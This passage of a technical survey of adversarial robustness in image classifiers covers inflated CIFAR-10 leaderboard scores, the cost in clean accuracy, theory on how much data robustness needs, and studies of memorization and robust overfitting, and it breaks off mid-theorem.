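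### Entries that stronger attacks lowered

The model with the highest AutoAttack score on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 75.28%, ranks second. It is Bartoldson's network with an added component, MeanSparse, which suppresses small deviations of the network's internal values from their averages. MeanSparse gives an attacker poor gradients, and when evaluators attacked the model using the smooth approximation of Athalye and colleagues, its robust accuracy fell to 73.10%.

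Three other entries have the same history. Each adds a component to a robust network that was already on the leaderboard.

| Data and added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse on Bartoldson's network | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse on Peng's network | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-10, neural ODE block on Rebuffi's network | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
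| CIFAR-100, MeanSparse on Wang's network | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

In all four cases, the modified network had higher robust accuracy than the original under AutoAttack but lower accuracy under the stronger attack. The error was largest for the neural ODE block, which passes the network's output through a differential equation. With this block, Rebuffi's network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been the 2021 record by almost five points. Evaluators found the error by computing adversarial perturbations on Rebuffi's original network and applying them to the modified one.

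Stronger attacks have changed the measured robust accuracy of ordinary adversarially trained networks much less. One attack that tries many target classes lowered several of Gowal's and Rebuffi's entries by 0.01 to 0.13 points, and another lowered the top CIFAR-100 entry from 42.67% to 42.66%. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) presents a newer attack that succeeds more often than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 models, including 54 of 60 on CIFAR-10. Most leaderboard figures are therefore a little too high. The large errors on the CIFAR-10 list involve unusual components, and the records in the first table don't depend on any of those.

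### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. Papers usually report the robust model's clean accuracy but not an ordinary model's, so *VanillaBench* compared all 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards with ordinary ones. The gaps below are in percentage points. The last column uses an ordinary network of the same design for comparison or, where no figure for that design existed, a related one.

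| Leaderboard | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The first row agrees with the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, whose 98 robust models have a mean clean accuracy of 87.49%. A caption in *VanillaBench* mistakenly gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy among these models, but 97 of the 98 exceed it. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, which is 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. *VanillaBench* picks these ten by AutoAttack score and so includes some of the inflated entries, but ranking by the lowest known robust accuracy changes the average by only about 0.1 points.

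The last column is the better guide to how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have stronger designs. It is still rough, because about half of the matches are to a related design. The 70-16 network, for example, is compared with an ordinary network with 40 layers and half the width. RobustBench lists an ordinary 28-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Carmon's network of the same design is 5.1 points below it on clean images, and Wang's is 2.3 points below. The drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 has therefore shrunk as robust accuracy has risen. But the ordinary network had no added images, and 20 million synthetic ones might have improved it too, in which case the true drop is larger than 2.3 points.

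A developer can also recover some clean accuracy by mixing the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. This method produced the CIFAR-10 entry with the smallest gap in clean accuracy to the best ordinary model, at 4.27 points. The entry has 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy, but it runs two large networks and a third that mixes their outputs.

### What the record means for an attacker

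A robust accuracy of 73.71% describes one attempt on one random image. An attacker often has several images to choose from and needs only one of them to work. If each image resists with probability 0.7371 and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of ten fails is

$$1 - 0.7371^{10} \approx 0.95$$

An attacker needed four images for the same chance of success against the 2017 network, which had a robust accuracy of 44.04%. After seven years of work on CIFAR-10, an attacker needs ten.

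Independence is a fair assumption for images drawn at random. Attacks on ten photographs of the same car would tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the chance of at least one success. The calculation also counts as successes the 6.3% of images that the network gets wrong without any attack. If the attacker may use only images that the network first classifies correctly, the attack fails on 78.7% of them, and the chance of at least one success in ten images is about 91%.

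These figures assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker has a copy of the network and can try the attack privately on many images, then use one that is known to work. *Position* (2025) similarly argues that because most defences respond to particular attacks, a motivated attacker can look for one that the developers did not consider.

A network would need a robust accuracy of 99.5% to limit an attacker with ten random images to a 5% chance of fooling it at least once, and 99.95% if the attacker had a hundred.

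## The view that there are too few training images

A shortage of training images could explain why every CIFAR-10 record on the leaderboard since 2019 has used extra images. Schmidt, Santurkar, Tsipras, Talwar and Mądry argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust classification can need far more training examples than ordinary classification, and that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard network robustly.

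### Two Gaussian classes

Their main theorems concern a model in which an example is a list of *d* numbers, which play the part of an image's colour values, with a label *y* that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One class centres on a mean vector θ and the other on −θ. Every coordinate also carries independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

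The length of θ is about √*d*, so a typical coordinate of the mean has size 1. The learner sees *n* labelled examples but not θ, and the attacker may then change each coordinate of a test example by up to ε. Schmidt and colleagues proved three results for noise up to a constant times *d*^(1/4):

- One training example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%, with high probability.
- A number of examples proportional to ε²√*d* is enough for a robust error of at most 1%, for budgets up to 1/4. (For very small budgets, one example is still enough.)
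- If the noise is a constant times *d*^(1/4) and θ is random, then any learning algorithm that has fewer than a constant times ε²√*d* / log *d* examples has a robust error of almost 50% on average. Always giving the same answer does as well.

For a fixed budget, robust classification therefore needs about √*d* times as many examples, up to a logarithmic factor. The third result holds for any classifier, even with unlimited computing power.

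The first two results use a very simple classifier. The learner flips the sign of the examples from the second class, averages all the examples to get a weight vector *w*, and labels a new example by the sign of the weighted sum *w*·*x*. By the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues about linear units, an attacker who knows *w* can shift this sum by ε‖*w*‖₁, where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The robust accuracy of any such classifier has an exact formula, which Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, give for general Gaussian data:

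$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\theta - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and ‖*w*‖₂ is the ordinary length of *w*. Setting ε to zero gives the clean accuracy.

### A worked example

This example uses 10,000 coordinates, a class mean of all ones, noise with a standard deviation of 5 and a perturbation budget of 0.25. The sign of a single coordinate matches the class only 58% of the time, but all 10,000 together are almost conclusive evidence of the class. The table gives typical values for a classifier equal to the sample mean.

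| Training examples | Average value of *w*·*x* for the first class | Largest shift by the attacker | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,170 | above 99.9% | 47% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 7,330 | above 99.9% | 93% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 6,100 | above 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 5,380 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| θ known exactly | 10,000 | 2,500 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

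With one example, robust accuracy depends somewhat on the draw and usually lies between 40% and 55%. (That the wide network of 2018 also reached 47% on CIFAR-10 is a coincidence.)

The weights learned from one example are mostly noise, because each is 1 plus an error of typical size 5. These errors do little harm on a clean test example, because they are unrelated to its noise and their contributions to the sum largely cancel. But the attacker knows the errors and pushes every coordinate in the direction that hurts, so the contributions add up. With perfect weights, the attacker could shift the sum by only 2,500, a quarter of the average example's distance from the boundary. The errors in the weights raise that to slightly more than the whole distance.

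The same reasoning gives the formula in the theorem. Averaging *n* examples reduces the error in each weight to σ/√*n*. When these errors dominate, the attacker can shift the sum by about 0.8·ε·*d*·σ/√*n*, where 0.8 is the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable. The average sum is *d*, so the classifier resists the attack once *n* is well above 0.64·ε²σ². If σ is proportional to *d*^(1/4), this threshold is proportional to ε²√*d*.

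### Why other learners also need more examples

To prove the third result, Schmidt and colleagues constructed a single attack that works against all learners. After *n* examples, the best estimate of θ is the sample mean multiplied by *n*/(σ² + *n*), which shrinks it towards zero. The attacker subtracts this estimate from test examples of the first class and adds it to those of the second. If every coordinate of the estimate is below ε, the attack stays within the budget. The training data then can't be used to tell the two classes apart, so every classifier is wrong half the time on average.

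The logarithm appears because the attack succeeds completely only if even the largest of the *d* coordinates is within the budget. It also makes the proved bound weak when *d* is moderate. In the worked example, the bound rules out success only with fewer than 0.02 training examples, so it rules out nothing. If the noise grows with *d*^(1/4) from the same starting point, the bound rules out learning from one example only when *d* exceeds about 90 million.

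Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, removed the logarithm by calculating the exact minimum error for this problem, including cases where the attacker can erase some coordinates but not others. Their analysis also suggests a better classifier than the sample mean. An attacker can erase any coordinate whose class mean is smaller than the budget ε, so a learner should ignore coordinates whose estimated mean is that small and reduce the others by ε.

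In the worked example, the better learner, given one training example, sets to zero every weight below 6.5 in absolute value and moves the others towards zero by 6.5. By the formula above, its robust accuracy is about 85%, against 47% for the sample mean, and its clean accuracy is still 99.7%. Most of the shortfall in the first row of the table therefore comes from the choice of classifier. Dan and colleagues saw the same weakness in the sample-mean classifier in a simulation with 50 coordinates. Its error levelled off above the best possible value as they raised the number of examples to 12,800, while the error of their own method kept approaching that value.

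In higher dimensions, choosing a better learner no longer helps. With a million coordinates, a budget of 0.25 and noise of 15.8, one example is enough for clean accuracy above 99.9%. But by Bhagoji and colleagues' formula, no learner given one example can exceed about 50% robust accuracy on average over randomly drawn class means. Robust accuracy does require more data than clean accuracy in this model, though a poor learner can make the difference look larger than it is.

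### Nearly binary images

The 90% robust accuracy on MNIST would be hard to explain if datasets generally had too few training images. Schmidt and colleagues explained it with a second model, a Bernoulli model, in which each coordinate is either +1 or −1, like the toss of a biased coin. A coordinate matches its class pattern with probability 1/2 + τ. MNIST resembles this model because most of its pixels are almost fully black or white.

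They chose τ so that one example is again enough for clean accuracy. A linear classifier, which labels examples by the sign of a weighted sum, again needs more data for robust accuracy. At budgets of about τ, it needs roughly √*d* examples, up to a logarithmic factor. At budgets above 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, however much data it learns from.

A non-linear classifier can avoid needing extra training data by first rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1. An attacker who can change each coordinate by less than 1 could move it from 1 to 0.1, for example, but not past zero, so rounding restores the original example exactly. One training example is then enough for robust accuracy too. The two models are equally easy to learn without an attacker but differ greatly with one, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to how much data robustness needs.

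The researchers tested this on real digits by replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed layer that passes on only pixel values above ε or above 1 − ε. The network then needed far fewer training images to become robust. At a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the layer gave nearly the best robust accuracy known at the time, even with ordinary training. An ordinary first layer could have learned the same operation, so the benefit came from supplying knowledge about the images in advance. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values are not close to binary, a similar layer made no significant difference.

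### Training on part of the data

Schmidt and colleagues also measured how robust accuracy changes with the number of real training images. They took random, class-balanced subsets of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, with each larger subset containing the smaller ones, and trained convolutional networks on them using PGD at several perturbation budgets. They then attacked every network with 20-step PGD. For each subset size and test budget, they kept the best result over all training budgets and network sizes, because they wanted to study the data rather than any one network.

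On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy took many more training images under attack than without one. SVHN gives the clearest evidence because it has more than 600,000 training images. Clean accuracy there levelled off well before robust accuracy reached its maximum, so the later images improved robustness but barely changed clean accuracy. CIFAR-10 has too few images to show such a plateau. Training on fewer than its 50,000 images reduced robustness, but the conclusion that more images would increase it is an extrapolation.

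The curves may also exaggerate the need for data. The researchers describe choosing the best training budget and network size for each subset, but not the best moment to stop training. Rice and colleagues' work on early stopping came two years later. If the networks trained on small subsets continued past their most robust point, stopping earlier would have recovered some of the missing accuracy without new images.

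### How the cost depends on the data

The Gaussian theorem covers a narrow set of cases because, as Dan and colleagues point out, it assumes a fixed distance between the classes, a budget of at most 1/4 and low noise. They solved the problem for any pair of Gaussian classes with the same covariance, and for many ways of measuring a change. With or without an attacker, the learner's error above the best possible is proportional to *d*/*n*, but the multiplier can be much larger under attack. For small L2 budgets, the attacker raises the multiplier by at most a constant factor. If the budget and the distance between the classes are both large, the factor can be exponential in *d*.

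In one of their examples, the best possible robust error depends on how the difference between the classes is spread over the coordinates. The example compares two problems that are equally easy without an attacker. Both have noise with standard deviation 1, a class mean of length 6 and an L∞ budget of 6/√*d*. In the first, the class mean is spread evenly over all *d* coordinates, so the attacker can erase the difference between the classes and no amount of training data helps. In the second, the whole difference lies in one coordinate. When *d* is large, the attacker can hardly change that coordinate, and the best robust error is far below one in a million.

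In all these models the classes overlap slightly. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) studies classes that a linear classifier can separate perfectly even under attack. If the classes are only just far enough apart for that, many boundaries separate the clean examples but only one resists every attack. To find it, a learner needs examples near the edges of the classes, and the number of examples required grows with *d*. The number required for clean accuracy does not. If the classes are further apart than the budget requires, the dependence on *d* disappears, and a simple form of adversarial training that attacks each example and updates the weights whenever the attack succeeds is enough.

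It is unclear which of these cases CIFAR-10 resembles. Bhagoji and colleagues measured L∞ distances between 2,000 training images of cats and 2,000 of horses and found the two classes very well separated. This is evidence against an unavoidable need for many more training images. But the favourable theorem covers only linear classifiers and the related kernel classifiers, and it requires such a classifier to separate the classes by a margin, which distance between the images does not guarantee.

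The number of training examples needed also depends on how strict the robustness requirement is. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) includes a constructed family of classifiers for which resisting all but a tiny share of the allowed changes takes no more examples than ordinary learning, while resisting every change can take many more. The weaker requirement offers little protection against an attacker, who searches for the rare changes that succeed.

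### Learners that vote

Two results from 2026 limit the claim in another way. They concern the number of examples that is enough for any data distribution. In ordinary learning, this number is proportional to the VC dimension of the family of classifiers (the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way) divided by the error the learner will accept. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved that the same number, up to a constant factor, is enough for robust learning when some classifier in the family is perfectly robust. Earlier bounds could be exponentially larger. Hanneke and Shaeiri also proved a matching result for families with no perfectly robust classifier.

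This doesn't contradict the Gaussian theorem. Linear classifiers on 10,000 coordinates have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so the worst distribution requires on the order of 10,000 examples with or without an attacker. The Gaussian data are far easier, so an attacker can raise the requirement from one example to several, or to hundreds in higher dimensions, and it will still be far below the worst case.

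The new results depend on Hanneke and Shaeiri's learning method. Its basic version keeps each training example with probability one half, fits a classifier to attacked versions of the examples kept, repeats this for other random subsets, and has the classifiers vote. An attacker can defeat a single classifier on an image with any allowed change that fools it, but defeating the vote takes one change that fools at least half of the classifiers. If each classifier fails on a different small set of changes, the vote withstands attacks even though each classifier can be fooled on its own.

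Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that for some families of classifiers with a VC dimension of only 1, no method that outputs one member of the family can learn robustly, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training of one network is such a method, so part of the robust generalization gap could come from relying on a single network. For this reason, Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest looking for better forms of adversarial training.

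This is still only a suggestion for real networks. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained on separate halves of the data, so the classifiers in a small vote may well fail on the same images. The vote may also have to be very large. Montasser constructed families for which the number of classifiers needed is exponential in the VC dimension; with even one fewer, the robust error can exceed 20% no matter how many training examples the learner has. A network that can fit any labelling of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, too high for the theorem to guarantee anything with that many images.

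### From the theorems to CIFAR-10

None of these results gives the number of images that CIFAR-10 would need. The Gaussian formula requires a class mean and a noise level, but photographs of cats do not scatter evenly around an average cat photograph. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found that most of the formal results rest on similarly simple artificial distributions. Multiplying 50,000 by the square root of 3,072 would give almost three million images, but no theorem supports that calculation.

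Schmidt and colleagues gave two reasons their lower bound might not apply to real images: the noise may be smaller than in their model, or the learner may start with useful knowledge about the classes. The bound covers algorithms that work for most possible class means, but an algorithm for photographs only has to work for photographs. Convolutional layers already supply some such knowledge, and the thresholding layer shows how much the right knowledge can reduce the number of training images needed on MNIST.

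More data does not necessarily help every training method. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) analyses adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data, using a simplified loss. When the attacker is weak, more examples lower the test loss. When the attacker's budget is close to the size of the class mean, the test loss first falls and then rises as examples are added, and the rise can last arbitrarily long. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) finds that in the Bernoulli model, more examples can widen the gap between a robust classifier and an ordinary one before closing it. Both results are consistent with the lower bound, because it applies to the best possible learner, which could always ignore the extra examples.

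The theory also limits what a learner can get from a given number of examples, but robust overfitting happens within a single training run on a fixed set of images. Early stopping improved the robust accuracy of Rice and colleagues' wide network by about eight points without any added images, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the gap at the end of training. The shortage may explain why even the best checkpoint does much worse on attacked test images than the final network does on attacked training images. Explaining why robust test error rises again after that checkpoint also requires knowing what the network learns from the same images late in training.

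## The view that networks memorize the attacks they train on

One answer to what a network learns late in training is that it memorizes. Here, memorization means that the network fits each attacked training image individually, without learning a rule that holds for new images. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, give a precise version for ordinary training, which comes from work by Feldman. The memorization score of training image *i* is

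$$\mathrm{mem}_i = \Pr[f(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr[f'(x_i)=y_i]$$

where *f* is a network trained on the full set and *f*′ a network trained on the same set without image *i*. The definition carries over to adversarial training if an answer counts as correct only when it withstands the attack.

Averaged over all training images, this score nearly equals the robust generalization gap, because an image left out of training is in effect a test image. A gap of 50 points means an average score of about one half, so adversarially trained networks do memorize in this sense. The open questions are which images they memorize and whether memorizing them makes the networks worse at resisting attacks on new images.

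*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this score for whole groups of CIFAR-10 images. It ranked the training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. On the hardest 5,000, robust accuracy reached up to 100% if the network had trained on them and was 0% if it had not. On the easiest 5,000, networks resisted many attacks even if they had not trained on those images. The 0% is partly a result of selecting images that networks often misclassify, but the 100% shows that a network can still fit them.

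### Training on random labels

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, tested how much a network can memorize when there is no rule to learn. They replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one and trained a Wide ResNet (28-10) against ten-step PGD at 8/255. Ordinary training fits random labels easily. Adversarial training makes this harder because the network must give the same random label to every allowed version of an image, which requires a far more complicated boundary between classes.

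TRADES achieved this. The table gives its accuracies in per cent, with and without two common regularizers: random image cropping and flipping, and a penalty on large weights.

| Labels | Regularizers | Clean, training | Robust, training | Clean, test | Robust, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | none | 99.73 | 99.65 | 77.53 | 37.47 |
| True | both | 99.50 | 97.28 | 84.26 | 49.16 |
| Random | none | 99.80 | 99.55 | 9.79 | 0.15 |
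| Random | both | 99.25 | 69.62 | 9.67 | 0.24 |

Dong and colleagues concluded that regularizers do not significantly affect a network's ability to memorize. The last row suggests otherwise for attacked images, since the two regularizers together lowered robust training accuracy by 30 points.

Plain PGD training failed on random labels at every budget from 2/255 up, although it succeeded at 1/255. Larger networks, a weaker attack and other optimizers or learning rates made no difference. The researchers traced the failure to unstable gradients. Let *L* be the loss on a clean image, *J* the loss on its attacked version, and *K* a bound on how fast the gradient changes as the image changes. For any two settings of the parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, they proved that

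$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\| \le \|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\| + 2\varepsilon K$$

When an update is small, the first term on the right is close to zero, but the second stays the same size. A small update can lead the attack to a quite different version of the image, whose gradient points in another direction. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so instability is possible but not proven. In measurements, the PGD gradient did change abruptly under small shifts of the parameters, and its direction for the same images was less consistent from one epoch to the next than under TRADES.

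TRADES avoids the problem because its first term is the loss on clean images. The network memorized the clean images for about 25 epochs, and its robust training accuracy rose only afterward. Dong and colleagues confirmed this explanation by starting PGD training on the clean loss and gradually shifting the weight to the attacked loss. PGD training then fitted the random labels too, so the network was already large enough to fit them.

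Networks trained on random labels are also a good test for theories of generalization, many of which use a complexity measure. This is a number computed from the trained network that should be lower when the generalization gap is smaller. Dong and colleagues compared four such measures on networks trained with true and with random labels. Two depend on the size of the weights, and one on how sharply the loss curves as the image changes. All three failed, and some networks trained on random labels had lower complexity than those trained on true labels. The fourth, which measures how flat the loss is as the weights change, was more reliable.

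These experiments show what a network can do, but not what it does when the labels are true. A further experiment, in which only some of the labels were random, comes closer to showing this. Test accuracy peaked before the network fitted the wrong labels and then fell, much as robust accuracy does with true labels.

### Hard images and one-hot labels

Dong and colleagues argued that true labels can act like wrong ones when images are attacked. A one-hot label assigns all the probability to one class. Some photographs lie close to the boundary between two classes, and the worst allowed change moves them closer to it or across it. A classifier should be uncertain about such an image, but the loss keeps falling until the network is fully confident in the label. On this account, robust overfitting begins when the network has learned the easier images and starts to fit the one-hot labels of the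 hard ones.

They gave two pieces of evidence. First, robust overfitting did not occur at small perturbation budgets, where one-hot labels suit nearly every version of an image that the budget allows. (*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* found that it still occurred at 2/255, but more weakly.) Second, the same images are hard for different networks. The rank correlation of the losses on training images was 0.85 between two networks that differed only in their random seed, and 0.78 between a Wide ResNet and a ResNet-18. Difficulty is therefore a property of the images, but this doesn't show whether fitting the hard ones does damage.

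Their remedy, temporal ensembling, discourages the network from becoming more confident about an image than it was earlier. It keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training image, updated every epoch to 90% of the old average plus 10% of the new prediction. A penalty grows with the squared distance between this average and the prediction on the attacked image. Easy images are unaffected because their averages are already confident, but the penalty keeps the network's confidence on hard images as low as it was before the learning rate cut.

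The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18, first at the best epoch and then at the last. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over three runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.9 → 41.6 | 46.6 → 38.2 |
| PGD with temporal ensembling | 50.4 → 49.4 | 51.4 → 50.6 |
| TRADES | 48.9 → 46.7 | 40.4 → 38.9 |
| TRADES with temporal ensembling | 49.4 → 48.8 | 51.5 → 50.2 |

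Temporal ensembling removed most of the decline in robust accuracy on a small network. A Wide ResNet (34-10) still lost 2.7 points under ten-step PGD, compared with 6.3 without it. Softening every label by the same amount helped much less, and accuracy on the ResNet-18 still fell by 4.6 points under AutoAttack, which fits the claim that particular images need softer targets. But temporal ensembling also raised accuracy at the best epoch, by 2.5 points under PGD on CIFAR-10, so it may do more than prevent late memorization.

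### High-confidence images

Lin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, looked for one pattern behind three kinds of overfitting. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the share of training images with a loss below 0.2 jumped by 20% after the first learning rate cut, just as the gap between training and test accuracy opened. They then dropped various groups of these high-confidence images from the rest of the run:

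- Dropping none gave a final test error of 4.84%.
- Dropping all of them gave 4.63%.
- Dropping only those that already had a low loss before the cut gave 5.57%.
- Dropping only those that reached a low loss after the cut gave 4.42%.

The network hardly forgot the images in the last group, whose average loss rose by only 0.01 after they were removed from the training set. Lin and colleagues called this combination of sudden confidence and lasting memory "over-memorization". However, the differences in test error are small, and the 4.63% has a standard deviation of 0.19 over three runs.

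Confidence also surged at the start of robust overfitting and of catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse that can follow training on a one-step attack. Although the network had trained only on attacked versions of the images, about 90% of the images it classified most confidently under attack were also among those it classified most confidently without one. The researchers could therefore use the loss on clean images to detect over-memorization in all three settings. They tried to counter it by either removing the high-confidence images or repeatedly altering them with standard image transformations.

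For PGD training on CIFAR-10, the measured effect of removal depends on the attack used. Final robust accuracy rose from 45.2% to 52.5% under 20-step PGD but fell from 42.7% to 32.9% under AutoAttack, so removal made the network less robust even though its accuracy under PGD improved. Altering the images instead of removing them worked better. With one set of transformations, final accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.6%, compared with 44.3% when the same transformations were applied to all images alike, but it was still 1.8 points below the best epoch. In one-step training on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy otherwise collapsed to 0%, the same method kept it at 42.5%. With another set of transformations, the method did not prevent the collapse on CIFAR-100.

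### Whether fitting hard images causes the decline

Memorization and the fall in robust test accuracy happen together, but this does not show that one causes the other. The best test is to remove the suspect images and compare the result with removing the same number at random. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) did this on CIFAR-10 in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*. They ranked the training images by the share of epochs in which a network classified the attacked version correctly, then trained new ResNet-18 networks on progressively smaller sets. With PGD training, robust overfitting disappeared once they had removed the lowest-ranked 30% of the images, and with TRADES it took about 50%. Removing images at random did not prevent the decline. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, which rules out the kind of false gain that appeared in Lin and colleagues' removal test.

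The low-ranked images also contribute little at the best epoch. When Dong, Liu and Shang removed 40% of the training set, the best robust accuracy fell by less than one point. Lee and colleagues found that removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4%, while removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.7%. Giving random labels to the hardest 5,000 barely changed the robust test curve.

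Clean accuracy, by contrast, fell from 87.2% to 84.7% without the 10,000 hardest images. These images do contain a rule that holds for new images, but an attacker can defeat it. Ordinary training on them alone gave 77.6% clean accuracy, almost as much as training on the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on them gave 8.7% robust accuracy, which is below chance, compared with 39.6% for the easiest 10,000.

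An experiment by Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, seems to contradict all this. When they removed images with a large loss shortly before robust overfitting began, robust accuracy still declined. It did not decline when they removed images with a small loss, starting at the beginning of training. They attributed the decline mainly to images whose loss became small only after the learning rate was cut.

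The two findings are compatible if the harm comes from images of middling difficulty, which the network fits only after the learning-rate cut. These images have a small loss by the time they do harm, but a ranking over the whole of training still counts them as hard. The training log of Rice and colleagues' ResNet-18 also suggests this. While its robust test error was rising, the number of training images the network fitted grew by only about 3,800 on net, and it never fitted the hardest third. Memorization can thus start long before the network fits all its training images, as it must if it is to explain the early onset of robust overfitting. This explanation is still a guess, because none of these studies removed only the images of middling difficulty. Yu and colleagues' removal of small-loss images also resembles the method that appeared robust under PGD but failed under AutoAttack.

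The removal experiments are good evidence that fitting hard images causes much of the late decline in robust accuracy. They do not show that memorization explains low robust accuracy in general, because the network trained without the 10,000 hardest images still misclassified nearly half of the attacked test images.

It is less clear how fitting some images makes a network worse on others. Dong, Liu and Shang conjectured that the network loses robust features while it learns the hard images. Lee and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier whose weight vector has a fixed length, so that putting more weight on a memorized feature leaves less for the robust one. In their formula for normal images, however, the smaller weight lowers accuracy only by being smaller relative to a constant that the classifier adds to its weighted sum, so accuracy would not change without that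 constant.

### Learning the signal and memorizing the noise

Any such theory must also explain why clean accuracy stays high while robust accuracy falls. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, a paper first posted in 2023, showed how a classifier can combine good clean accuracy on new images, near-perfect robust accuracy on training images and poor robust accuracy on new ones. They assumed that the classes are more than two budgets apart and that a network of moderate size classifies clean images well but fails under attack. Call that network *f*_clean and define

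$$f_S(x)=\begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x \text{ is within the budget of training image } x_i\\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This classifier is an ordinary network, *f*_clean, with a lookup table added. The table covers every attacked training image and gives it the right label. A new image normally falls outside the table, so *f*_clean classifies it correctly unless it has been attacked. The table adds parameters roughly in proportion to the number of training images times the number of values in each, whereas a truly robust classifier can need vastly more.

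That such a classifier exists does not mean that training finds it. Li and Li therefore analysed a two-layer convolutional network on artificial images made of patches. One patch contains a signal that is the same for all images of a class, apart from its sign, which gives the class. The others contain random noise, different in every image. The loss combines clean and attacked images, and training goes through three phases:

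1. The weights grow along the signal, which all images share, until the network classifies clean images correctly.
2. This growth almost stops. Clean images now add little to the loss, and the attack has shrunk the signal so far that attacked images hardly strengthen it.
3. The attacked images still have a high loss, and the network lowers it through their noise patches. The weights grow along each image's own noise until the network classifies every attacked training image correctly.

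A new image has new noise, so what the network memorized does not help classify it. The clean test error and the robust training error both approach zero, while the robust test error is at least about one half.

The result depends on strong assumptions about the attacker, who may change only the signal patch and has a budget just too small to erase it. On real photographs an attacker can change every pixel, including those the network has memorized. In Li and Li's simulation, unlike in the theorem, the attacker could erase the signal completely, because the signal and the budget both had size 10. No classifier could therefore have exceeded 50% robust accuracy on test data. The simulated network ended with 100% robust accuracy on the training data, and with 98.5% clean accuracy and 17.5% robust accuracy on test data. The theorem also describes only the end of training. It accounts for a robust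 generalization gap, but an explanation of the late decline would also have to show that robust test accuracy was once higher, and the theorem does not prove this.

Lee and Chung proved a related theorem closer to the experiments with hard images. In their model, a small share of the training images is unlearnable. The network learns the true feature from the other images and memorizes the noise in at least one unlearnable image. Again, robust training error goes to zero and robust test error is at least about one half.

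### When fitting everything does no harm

A model can sometimes fit its training data completely, noise included, and still do well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, proved that this can happen in adversarial training of a simplified vision transformer, after others had done so for linear classifiers and two-layer networks. Their artificial images also have one signal patch and several noise patches, but the attacker may change every patch by an L2 distance of up to τ. If the signal is strong enough for the number of training images, the robust training loss becomes as small as desired and

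$$\text{robust test error} \le \exp\!\left(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|}\Big)^{2}\right)$$

Here ‖μ‖ is the length of the signal, *d* the number of values in a patch, SNR the signal-to-noise ratio and *C* a constant.

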